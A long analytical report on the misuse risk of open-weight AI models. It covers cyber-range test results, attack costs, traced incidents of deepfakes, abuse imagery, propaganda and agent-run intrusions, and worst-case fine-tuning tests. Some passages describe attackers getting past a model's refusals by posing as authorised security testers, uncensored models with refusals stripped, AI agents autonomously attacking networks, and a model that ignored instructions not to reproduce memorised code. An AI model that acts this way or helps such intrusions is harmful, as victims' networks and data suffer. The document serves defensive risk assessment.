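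The British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 and published their findings on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it well below the best American models. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, equivalent to completing about five of the 16 steps for each flaw, and it never reached the final step. The leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, or about twelve steps, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

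On the range, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, but it finished the whole attack once. The institutes concluded from this that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible reason for K3's weakness at exploits. The White House alleged that Moonshot trained K3 partly on Claude's answers. If it did, those answers would have contained little advanced hacking, because Anthropic's filters block such requests. A closed developer's safeguards would then also slow gains in hacking ability among open models trained on its models' answers. This explanation is plausible, but the test results cannot confirm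 the allegation it depends on.

In August Z.AI released GLM-5.3, after a two-week delay for more safety testing. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, ran it through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an openly available model, and refused none. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten, though in a different set of scenarios.

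Other testers thought GLM-5.3 was closer to the best models. Anthropic, a competitor of Z.AI, found that it wrote working exploits in 12 percent of attempts, compared with 14 percent for Mythos. CAISI's parent agency put it about four months behind the leading American systems. The testers disagree less than they seem to, because an open model can be nearly level with Mythos, the best closed model of the spring, and still be far behind GPT-6 Astra, the stronger model that was the best by autumn.

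In separate tests, Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after the testers had told it not to. This affects how such scores should be interpreted, because a test that counts only successes gives the same mark to a model that reproduces a published answer from memory and one that works it out. The problem matters most for benchmarks built on known flaws, such as ExploitBench, and much less for a private range.

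The largest change came with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reported that Moonshot published the weights in November, after cutting hacking material from the training data. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the model matched Anthropic's closed Claude Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones.

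*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes the first of these ranges, Doing Life, as a small company network with antivirus software on every machine. Both models used the same tools and had no internet access. AISI switched off the safeguards on Mythos 5 and ran Kimi as Moonshot offered it through its API. Kimi finished Doing Life in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two.

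A difference of one success in ten attempts is too small to show that Kimi is better. With three successes in ten, the true success rate could plausibly be from 7 to 65 percent, and with two, from 3 to 56 percent. But the results do show that an open-weight model can now sometimes take over a network with basic modern protection, which AISI had not seen before at this level.

In July AISI had warned that its estimate of the lag between closed and open models could not predict whether open models would reproduce the unusually large jump that closed models had made in the spring. By December one open model, Kimi, had done so. It launched about four months after the release of Mythos 5, and its weights came out about five months after that release. Ten attempts are too few to tell whether Kimi matches Mythos 5 or only the slightly weaker Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. If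 it matches only Mythos Preview, the lag to the weights is nearer seven months. Either figure is consistent with AISI's judgement that the gap has broadly held.

The closed models have moved ahead again. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 it completed. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that both successful models had their safeguards against helping with hacking disabled, so the public could not expect the same help from them.

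### The cost of an attack

*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each success by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. If that figure excludes failed attempts, and those cost as much, an attacker who succeeds three times in ten should expect to spend about $140 per success. AISI gave no comparable figure for Mythos 5.

Prices also vary widely between models. AISI's testers limited each attempt at The Last Ones to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. At the developers' advertised prices, an attempt of that length cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro was also the weakest of the four, so price per attempt is a poor guide by itself. It is fairer to compare two models only on tasks that both solve every time. On such tasks, Opus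 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro.

The models that can complete the hardest range, Zero Energy, do so at low cost. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168, and its fastest successful run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429.

These sums are very small compared with what a successful attack can earn. The ransom that Colonial Pipeline paid would cover about 100,000 attacks at $42 each. Low prices also make an unreliable model more useful, because an attacker can afford to keep trying. If each attempt had a 30 percent chance of success and the attempts were independent, five attempts would have an 83 percent chance of producing at least one success. Real attempts are probably not independent, because whatever stops the first may also stop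 the rest, and a failed attempt can alert the victim. But an attacker with many possible victims can move on to another.

As with the fraudulent emails in the earlier example, saving criminals skilled labour adds much harm only if they were limited by a shortage of it, rather than by the difficulty of getting into a network or collecting a ransom without being caught.

### What the tests leave out

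All these tests simplify real attacks. Some simplifications make a model look more dangerous than it is, and others make it look less so.

| What the tests leave out | Effect on the result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Active defenders | Overstates the danger | Nobody notices the intruder, cuts off its access or repairs the damage |
| Alarms | Overstates it | The model loses nothing by doing things that would set off a security alert |
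| Getting in | Overstates it | The attack begins with access to the network already in hand |
| Real industrial equipment | Probably overstates the danger of physical damage | Real plants differ from one another and often have separate safety systems and manual controls |
| Full elicitation, meaning every effort to get the best out of a model | Understates it | Testers limit the tokens, use simple supporting software and do not tune the model for hacking |
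| A skilled human partner | Understates it | The model works alone, but a criminal could help it past the step where it stalls |

The limit on tokens can make a large difference to a model's score. Mythos Preview was still making progress on The Last Ones when it reached its limit of 100 million, and AISI expected it to do better with more. AISI also made no special effort to improve the performance of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and thinks it slightly underestimated what they can do. Such underestimates matter more for open-weight models than for closed ones because anyone can keep working on the weights after the test, so a score on release day is closer to a minimum than a maximum.

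AISI tests closed models with their safeguards switched off, which is the right choice for measuring ability. But an open model and a closed model with equal scores can still differ greatly in how much they help an attacker, depending on how well the closed model's safeguards work in public use.

The lack of defenders is probably the most serious omission for a large electricity company or bank, which employs people to watch its network. AISI cautions that success on the new ranges does not necessarily mean a model could break into a well-defended network. Success on Zero Energy addresses part of this objection, because its security was better and no route had been deliberately built in for an attacker, but only closed models have beaten it, not open-weight ones.

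A small water company or rural clinic may resemble The Last Ones more closely than a bank does if nobody watches its network at night and its software is years out of date. There is also some evidence that the skills carry over from simulations. AISI describes a leading model that found an unintuitive five-step route to other users' data in a cloud computing system, for under £150 in tokens.

The evidence is weakest for physical damage. The results above for open-weight models come from tests on browser flaws and simulated company networks, and Cooling Tower is also a simulation, with seven steps. An attacker who reached the controls of a real power station would still need to know what those controls do and how operators would respond. But Colonial Pipeline stopped delivering fuel after an attack on its business computers alone, so a model that can take over only an ordinary company network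 could still disrupt infrastructure.

### The lag as preparation time

The lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare. When a closed model reaches a new level of ability, its developer can let security teams use it while blocking most attackers. The teams can use it to look for weaknesses and repair them before anyone can download an equally capable model.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November 2026. If open-weight models remain 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, one able to beat Zero Energy would arrive between mid-March and mid-June 2027. The NCSC expects open models to reach the current closed level sometime in 2027, which is consistent with this estimate. Both forecasts are based on a short record, and the gap could widen if closed developers stopped others from learning from their models' answers, or if open developers held back dangerous abilities.

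Defenders do not get all of this period. They first need access to the closed model, then software makers have to write fixes, called patches, and their customers have to install them. Suppose the open model arrives five months after the closed one. A software maker gets access to the closed model after one month and takes two more to find and patch a flaw, and a hospital takes another four to install the patch. The hospital is then protected against that flaw after seven months, two months after the open model arrives. Either cutting the hospital's delay to two months or delaying the open model by two months would close this gap.

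Software makers now fix flaws much faster. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update by November, and that the Linux project, whose software runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand in a month. Officials had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks. But Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents, mainly because AI can now find and exploit old weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for too long.

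Patching is harder for organisations that cannot stop their machines or do not have the staff. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A criminal loses little if an AI agent crashes a victim's server, but a hospital that lets an agent change its systems could harm its own patients. Faster models may therefore save attackers more time than they save hospitals.

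The same problem is worse for infrastructure that operators expect to run for decades. NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns of AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years and blames years of underspending on technology. A lag of a few months between closed and open models is long enough to update a browser, but an operator that needs two years to replace an old control system would have to start well before any closed model showed that the system was vulnerable.

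## Harm already done with open models, and how it is traced

Demonstrated harm is harm that has already occurred and that investigators can trace to open-weight models. Laboratory tests show what a model could do to a network, but not whether anyone has used one that way. By December 2026, the evidence was strongest for sexual images, weaker for propaganda and weakest for network intrusions, although researchers had described several intrusions as carried out largely by AI.

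### What an incident must show

An incident counts as demonstrated harm from an open release only if investigators can establish four things:

- someone used an open-weight model;
- the model ran outside its developer's control;
- the model made a difference to what happened;
- somebody measured the harm.

When a model is misused, people often forget to ask who controlled it. DeepSeek publishes its weights, but it also sells access to its models through a hosted service, where it can apply the same safeguards as the developer of a closed model. Withholding the weights would not have stopped a criminal who used that service. Misuse is relevant to whether DeepSeek should have published the weights only if the criminal used a copy running elsewhere, either on their own machine or with another hosting company.

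To apply the concept of marginal risk to a past incident, investigators ask whether the model made a difference. They cannot rerun the incident without the model, so they depend on indirect signs, such as a jump in abuse just after a release or offenders' own explanations of why they chose a tool.

Measuring the harm means counting victims, stolen records, lost money or changed beliefs. Downloads, published articles and attempted break-ins are easier to count, but they only measure activity.

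### Sexual deepfakes and images of child abuse

Most people who make deepfakes of a particular person with an open-weight image generator use a small add-on file called a LoRA. After someone trains the LoRA on photographs of that person, the generator can produce new pictures of them. The training requires access to the generator's original weights but doesn't change them. It can take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

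In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted such add-ons and other altered models on Civitai, a site where people share image generators. They found 34,439 tagged "Celebrity", which users had downloaded 14.9 million times by the end of 2024. Many of the people depicted were not celebrities in the usual sense. More than a thousand of the models had tags referring to Instagram, and one depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 followers there. A single user had uploaded 975 of the models.

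The researchers then read the names and descriptions of 15,349 variants of two popular open-weight generators, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face. About 2,080 of them were for making deepfakes, and 96 percent of those depicted women. The researchers found no sign that any of the people depicted had consented.

These figures measure the supply of tools. They do not show how many sexual images people made, because Hawkins and colleagues count any realistic fake picture of a real person as a deepfake, and one download may lead to no pictures or to thousands. Only 14.5 percent of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "sexy", and 0.2 percent were tagged "nude", but Civitai forbids sexual pictures of real people, so uploaders have a reason to hide what a model is for. The researchers did not generate pictures to check, for ethical reasons.

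The study contains good evidence that an open release made a difference. Uploads of deepfake models jumped in August 2024, the month the company Black Forest Labs released the weights of Flux, even though Stable Diffusion was already available. In December, 44 percent of new Flux add-ons on Civitai were for deepfakes.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and works to remove it, counted 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of such abuse in 2025 (*Harm without limits*, 2026). Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before. The total number of images and videos rose by 14 percent (*‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 2026).

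Together, the two growth rates imply that the number of still images fell by about a third in 2025, to roughly 4,600, while the number of videos rose. If 8,029 was 14 percent more than the previous total, that total was about 7,040, and nearly all of it was still images.

In its latest count, the IWF found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, which Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, compares with 4,512 in all of 2025. The new figure covers only still images, as InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026) points out, so it isn't comparable with the 8,029. If the second half of 2026 matches the first, the yearly number of still images will be about 2.8 times the 2025 figure but only about 1.8 times the 2024 figure, a large increase in either case. This assumes that the IWF counted in the same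 way each year.

The IWF's totals include images from both open and closed generators. Its evidence about open weights comes from what its analysts see on offenders' forums. The analysts describe open models as "the tool of choice" for offenders, who can run them privately, without filters and without leaving records with a company. On one dark web forum, analysts found 202 custom models in December 2025. Some reproduced the likenesses of children the analysts knew from real abuse images.

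On some of these forums, users also warn one another against hosted tools such as Grok Imagine, xAI's image generator, because the company could identify them. Some forums ban people who try to use such tools for this purpose. These warnings and bans are unusually direct evidence that running a model outside its developer's control matters to offenders. But these communities care a great deal about anonymity, and less careful offenders may use hosted tools and never visit the forums.

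Closed tools have also produced sexual deepfakes. In early 2026, users of Grok made enough of them to cause a public dispute, and *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind such images, cites an NBC News report that Apple threatened to remove Grok from its App Store. Some of the abuse would therefore continue even if nobody published another open-weight generator. But Apple could threaten xAI, the company behind Grok, and xAI could change its filters for every user at once, while neither is possible with a generator that runs on a private computer.

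Measuring the injury to victims is harder than counting images. The IWF cites a 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection in which nearly 70 percent of survivors said they constantly feared that someone who had seen their images would recognise them. The survey predates image generators, so it shows how badly the circulation of abuse images hurts people but cannot show how much AI has added. AI-generated abuse images still come closer than any other case to demonstrated harm from open weights. Investigators know that offenders use open models privately and why they prefer them, and have seen the results, but cannot say what share of the images or victims open models account for.

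### Propaganda from a self-hosted model

CopyCop is a covert Russian network that publishes propaganda through fake news sites. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counted more than 300 new sites between January and September 2025, aimed at readers in the United States, France, Germany, Canada and elsewhere. Recorded Future, a security company, believes that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs them with support from Russian military intelligence.

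Several clues, each weak alone, together make a strong case that the network uses its own copy of a Llama model. Some articles still contained stray model output, such as a note giving the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2023. A web address linked to Dougan displayed a login page for Open WebUI, a program people often use to chat with models on their own servers. During an interview on French television, Dougan's screen showed code that called Ollama, which runs models locally. He also told a meeting in Moscow that he had asked the Russian news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune Western models on, and he mentioned an "uncensored" Llama.

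Recorded Future also named two altered versions of Llama 3 that the network might be using, though this is less certain. The company chose them because they were the most popular uncensored versions and their training data ended at roughly the right time.

Open models clearly suited Dougan, who complained that Western models were biased against Russia and wanted to retrain them. It is less clear how much they helped the network. Removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions, and Recorded Future thinks this is why CopyCop kept publishing articles that contained the model's own remarks. The network has always produced plenty of text, and an early account, Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*, put its output at more than 19,000 articles a month.

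The network's reach is much smaller than its output suggests. Of 35 new sites aimed at Americans, only six had published CopyCop's own fabricated stories or received a mention on social media. The other 29 only republished rewritten news. A year earlier, Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* also found that social media users had shared little of the AI-generated content.

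Recorded Future nevertheless considers CopyCop's impact significant compared with other Russian networks, because some of its fabrications spread widely. These are mainly forged documents, deepfake videos and interviews with fake whistleblowers, which pro-Russian influencers promote. The Llama model's articles instead fill the sites with ordinary-looking news, so that a forged story appears to come from a real newspaper.

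To blame the open model for the damage, an investigator would have to show that people believed the forgeries because of the articles around them. That is possible, but social media engagement cannot prove it. Likes and shares do not measure whether anyone changed their mind, and most people who see a forged video there may never visit the site that first published it.

### Did the DeepSeek attackers run their own copies?

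In July 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a hacking campaign by a Chinese-speaking attacker who used a DeepSeek model. The model worked through Hermes Agent, an open-source program that lets a model use other software and carry out many steps in a row. The attacker sent instructions through Telegram, and the agent then looked for vulnerable systems, collected attack code and began attacks on its own. IANS's *Threat Actor Uses DeepSeek to Launch Autonomous Cyberattack Campaign* (2026) reports 460 targets.

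The agent was better at finding targets than at breaking into them. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) lists three flaws that the agent tried to exploit by itself. It failed each time because the target required a login or had turned off automatic login. The attacker did steal data, but by manually exploiting a flaw in Citrix network equipment. The campaign did not fully compromise any of its intended targets.

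Reports of the case do not show whether the attacker used DeepSeek's online service or a downloaded copy of the model. IANS calls the models "open-weight LLMs", which is accurate but does not show where they ran. According to breached.company, a security news site, the attacker's exposed server contained API keys, which are passwords that let a program use an online service. If one of the keys was for DeepSeek, the model probably ran on DeepSeek's machines. But the keys could also have been for Telegram or the search tool the agent used to find targets.

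The attacker more likely used DeepSeek's model through a hosted service than on private hardware. The attacker had also set up Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax models and tried Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. One person can easily rent access to all of these, but would need very expensive hardware to run several large models privately. If DeepSeek was the host, the case is a reason to demand better monitoring from DeepSeek, but it is little evidence for or against publishing weights.

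In August TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, said that hacking groups with links to the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine tasks to AI. In Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), the researchers said that they could not always identify the model, and that hackers like DeepSeek's models partly because they can customise them. This may mean that the hackers download the weights, since a hosted service allows less alteration, but the researchers were explaining the models' general popularity, not describing particular attacks.

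The doubling is also hard to interpret. Comparing the same groups before and after they adopted AI cannot rule out other causes, such as new government orders or more staff, and the number of attacks does not measure the damage done. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026), an opinion article, cites Taiwanese government figures of 2.4 million attempted intrusions a day in 2024 and 2.63 million in 2025. Hardly any of these can have done serious harm, since the government kept working.

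Lee also describes QScan, which Chinese contractors operated from 2018 until June 2026 to scan for vulnerable systems on a large scale. They built it years before AI agents could do this work. Large-scale scanning therefore belongs in the baseline, and a model that only scans for targets may add little to what such groups can already do.

The intrusion with the best-documented harm used a model that nobody has identified. In early July, attackers ran up to eight AI agents against Taiwanese government systems for four days. According to the Israeli security firm Dream, whose findings Lee summarises, the agents took over at least 85 accounts and stole more than 2,500 personnel records. They then targeted the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an intrusion but reported no disruption, so this was spying rather than harm to infrastructure.

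Dream could not determine which model the attackers used. They got past the model's safeguards by claiming that the attack was an authorised security test. This slightly suggests that they had not retrained the model, because they would not have needed the excuse if its refusals had been removed. It doesn't show where the model ran, since a downloaded model can also refuse requests until someone removes that behaviour.

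The next table applies the four questions to the main cases.

| Case | Open-weight model? | Outside its developer's control? | Did it make a difference? | Measured harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake models on Civitai and Hugging Face | Yes | Yes, once users download them | Probably | Downloads, but not images or victims |
| AI-generated child abuse imagery | Yes on offenders' forums; unknown for the total | The same | Probably, since offenders avoid hosted tools | Images and videos, but not by type of model |
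| CopyCop | Very likely | Very likely | A little, by making fake sites look real | Articles and some engagement, but not changed beliefs |
| DeepSeek campaign, July 2026 | Yes | Unknown, probably hosted | It found targets; its own break-ins failed | Login cookies from three systems |
| Chinese state-linked groups, August 2026 | Often | Unknown | Possibly | Number of attacks, but not damage |
| Taiwanese government, July 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Probably | 85 accounts and 2,500 records |

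### How investigators trace a model

The best evidence comes from a provider's logs, which record who sent which requests and when. Chinese state-backed hackers used Anthropic's closed Claude model in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. Anthropic's staff found and stopped the campaign, according to CryptoSlate's *How Anthropic stopped AI agents working for Chinese state-sponsored spy campaign*. They could do this only because every request had passed through the company's servers.

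Logs help the public only if the provider searches them and reports what it finds. Lee writes that the companies behind Chinese models do not report criminal use. Outsiders may therefore learn as little about a case involving DeepSeek's hosted service as about one involving a downloaded copy, even though DeepSeek could have evidence of the hosted case. This is one reason the July and August cases are hard to classify.

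Download counts are a rough measure of how widely a model has spread, because one person can download a file several times or pass a single copy to a thousand people. They don't show who has the model or what they do with it. Counts from public sites also miss the worst material. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on Civitai for making realistic pictures of children, and the site reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models for generating child abuse imagery. The 202 models that the IWF found were on a hidden forum that publishes no such statistics.

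Files and text sometimes contain clues to their origin. An image may include hidden data naming the generator and add-on that produced it, but IWF notes that offenders can often remove this data completely. Text may include a model's stray remarks, as CopyCop's did. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) found that AI agents attack with standard tools but leave distinctive signs of how they work. These signs can reveal that an agent carried out the attack, but they are less useful for identifying the model, because an attacker can connect the same agent software to many models.

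Investigators can answer nearly every question if they can examine the attacker's own server, which may hold the weights, the program that runs them, or the keys and addresses of a hosted service. They rarely get that access. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* explains that investigators could study the July campaign only because the agent accidentally published its own files. Unit 42's Andy Piazza told IT Brew that his team could then read the attacker's settings and instructions to the models. Police can sometimes seize equipment, though usually long after an attack and only in countries that cooperate.

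When users host a model themselves, no provider has logs of what they did. The victim sees only the resulting emails, images or network traffic, which may look the same whichever model produced them. Investigators then have to wait for the user to make a mistake, so the known cases come disproportionately from careless people. CopyCop left its model's remarks in the text it published, and the July attacker's agent put its files on the internet. A skilled group that checks its text and secures its server could use open weights for years without being counted.

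### Errors in both directions

This difficulty makes counts of harm from open models too low and distorts comparisons with closed ones. Suppose that criminals commit 100 crimes with closed models and 100 with open models they run themselves. If 60 percent of the crimes with closed models come to light through providers' logs, and 5 percent of the others through chance mistakes, the public record will contain 60 cases involving closed models and 5 involving open ones. Closed models will seem twelve times as dangerous, although criminals used both kinds equally often.

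The IWF faces a related problem because it must decide which images are AI-generated before it can count them. Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026) reports that analysts look for obvious mistakes in a picture, among other signs. Generators make fewer mistakes as they improve. The IWF says its analysts can sometimes recognise a fake only because they know the child and that the event never happened. A realistic fake of an unknown child may therefore be counted as a real photograph. Analysts also cannot see what people make and keep on their own devices or share through encrypted messages.

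Loose labels inflate the figures, sometimes by crediting AI with work that people did. Unit 42 wrote that manual exploitation caused the confirmed damage in the July campaign, but IANS's summary says the AI agent targeted the flaws and "ultimately" obtained login cookies from three systems. A reader of the summary would conclude that a model had broken in by itself, which the detailed record does not support.

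Attacks that used an open-source agent are also sometimes mislabelled as attacks that used an open-weight model. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) describes break-ins with Cairn, an open-source agent framework. Dream found that the attackers in Taiwan had combined two open-source frameworks. Such a framework is ordinary software that passes instructions between a model and other tools. It can work with open or closed models, so its presence does not show that anyone used open weights.

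A label such as "fake" may also cover images made without AI. Children in Britain can use a service called Report Remove to ask for the removal of sexual images of themselves. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports in which the child believed the image was fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* explains that this category includes any form of image editing and records what the child believes. People are surely using AI tools to manipulate pictures of real children, but the increase that InternetUA presents as evidence of this may include other kinds of editing.

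Databases of AI incidents can repeat such errors, because many of their entries come from news stories. The OECD's *AI-Powered Russian Disinformation Network Expands with Hundreds of Fake News Sites* (2025) classifies CopyCop as an AI incident based on an article. Its AI-generated summary states that the campaign is "undermining public trust". Recorded Future did not measure public trust, and it found that most of the American sites it examined attracted no attention on social media. The number of entries in such a database may grow because harm is growing, because journalists are writing more about AI, or both.

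Overcounting and undercounting do not conveniently cancel out. In simple terms:

**Recorded cases = real cases × share traced + false attributions**

A database could list the same number of attacks with self-hosted open models even if the real number differed tenfold. Suppose it lists 50. If there were really 200 attacks and investigators traced 5 percent of them, 10 entries are correct and 40 are mistakes. If there were really 20 attacks and investigators traced the same share, one entry is correct and 49 are mistakes.

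Security firms could reduce the false attributions with fairly little effort. A firm that obtains an attacker's files can usually look for model weights, software such as Ollama and connections to a provider's servers, and could report which of these it found. It could also separate what the model did from what a person did, as Unit 42 did for individual flaws. Databases could then record "unknown" where nobody has established where a model ran. These steps would not help with attacks that leave no trace, whose number investigators can only estimate.

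## Testing the versions others could make of a model

Because so much misuse of open-weight models leaves no trace, developers need to test for danger before they release a model. A criminal can alter the model before using it, so a useful test estimates the abilities of the most harmful version that a capable outsider could make.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's study of its gpt-oss models, includes a biology test with open-ended questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. Human experts score about 20 percent. The version that OpenAI released scored zero because it refused to answer. A version that OpenAI had trained to comply and to be better at biology beat the experts. A tester who examined only the released version would have mistaken its refusals for an inability to answer.

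Outsiders can change a model in two main ways: they can train it to stop refusing or to do a harmful task better. The second can happen without bad intent, since a company that trains an open model for legitimate security work may also make it better at hacking.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI made both changes to the larger of the two gpt-oss models. It assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software, specialist data and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but who could not build an equally good model from scratch.

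For biology, OpenAI trained the model on specialist questions and on finding errors in laboratory instructions, and let it search the web. For hacking, OpenAI used 264 capture-the-flag challenges and blocked websites with their solutions. It compared the altered model with its own closed o3 model and three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. In most of the biology tests, it used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker might get by evading a closed model's safeguards.

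| Test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge of biological threats | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory instructions | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Open-ended questions about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished experiments | Lower | Clearly higher |
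| Four outside biology tests, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional hacking challenges | Lower | Not compared |
| Simulated networks, without hints | Both scored zero | Not compared |

The extra training hardly improved the model's hacking. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so OpenAI had no refusals to remove. Most of the model's failures came from general weaknesses, such as mismanaging time or giving up too early. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three quarters of them. An attacker searching published code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden in a live network probably could not.

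OpenAI released gpt-oss. It had rated o3 below its "High" danger level, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, and the altered gpt-oss performed no better overall than o3. OpenAI also concluded that gpt-oss would advance the biological abilities of existing open models only slightly, if at all.

OpenAI did not alter the rival open models in the same way, so the study probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added to what they already offered. But OpenAI also used small training sets and simple supporting software, and it did not try restoring the biological material it had filtered out of the original training data. A better-equipped attacker might therefore have produced a more dangerous version of gpt-oss.

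### Whose skill, money and time to assume

The result of a worst-case test depends heavily on the attacker the tester imagines. Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes, each with four or five levels: skill with AI, knowledge of the harmful subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. The table shows the three attributes that most directly determine how much effort a tester should put into altering a model.

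| Level | Skill with AI models | Money | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uses existing services | Under $1,000 | Less than a day |
| 2 | Runs a model independently | $1,000 to $50,000 | A day to a week |
| 3 | Builds software around models | $50,000 to $1 million | A week to a month |
| 4 | Changes a model's weights | $1 million to $10 million | One to six months |
| 5 | Invents methods new to the field | Over $10 million | More than six months |

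Zhang based the money levels on the cost of past attacks. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars.

An attacker can rank high on one attribute and low on another. One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised microbiology researcher who works alone in a university laboratory for several months, with less than $1,000 and little experience of AI. Another is a criminal gang of five that builds software around models and has more than $50,000, but wants results within a week. Calling both "moderately capable" would hide what each needs from a model. The researcher already knows the biology and might want help with planning, while the gang needs information about its targets. A tester would therefore use participants with scientific training for the first case, and a small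 team working over several sessions for the second.

OpenAI's imagined attacker is at level 4 for both skill and money, which neither the researcher nor the gang reaches. But with open weights, one expert can publish an altered version of a model that other people can then misuse. The CopyCop propaganda network, for example, probably used uncensored Llama models that others had altered and published.

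This suggests using two profiles in one test, one for the most capable person likely to alter the model and share the result, and one for the person who then uses it. If testers assume that one expert does both, the altered model may look dangerous but add little harm, because, as Zhang notes, people with deep expertise need only marginal help. The model may never be altered at all if they assume that one novice does both. The greatest uplift may come when a novice uses a model that an expert has altered, and testers who assume a single attacker would miss it.

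Zhang recommends that developers commit to an attacker profile before testing, much as medical researchers register their plans before a trial. Otherwise a developer could decide after seeing the results that only a weak attacker was realistic. The profile would also settle practical choices, such as whether a model gets five attempts at a task or a hundred.

Few developers describe the attacker this specifically. Zhang examined the safety policies of twelve companies in April 2026. The most concrete description, from the startup Magic, was of a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others used labels such as "low-skilled" without defining them, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attacker. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly published no such descriptions.

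### What newer releases have done

The best-known tests of open-weight models since gpt-oss have mostly examined the developer's own version. UK AISI and CAISI, for example, published their results for Kimi K3 while Moonshot could still change its plans, but they tested K3 itself rather than a version retrained for hacking.

Z.AI published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The nonprofit SaferAI gave the model hacking tasks and biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, and it refused none. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

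A model that refuses nothing is easier to assess. OpenAI had to train gpt-oss to comply before it could measure the model's knowledge of biological threats, whereas SaferAI could measure GLM-5.2's abilities directly. SaferAI's test already covers the first kind of alteration, removing refusals. It does not cover the second, in which an outsider trains the model to become more skilled. The gpt-oss results suggest that such training adds little, but they are weak evidence because they come from one model much less capable than GLM-5.2.

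### Removing dangerous material before training

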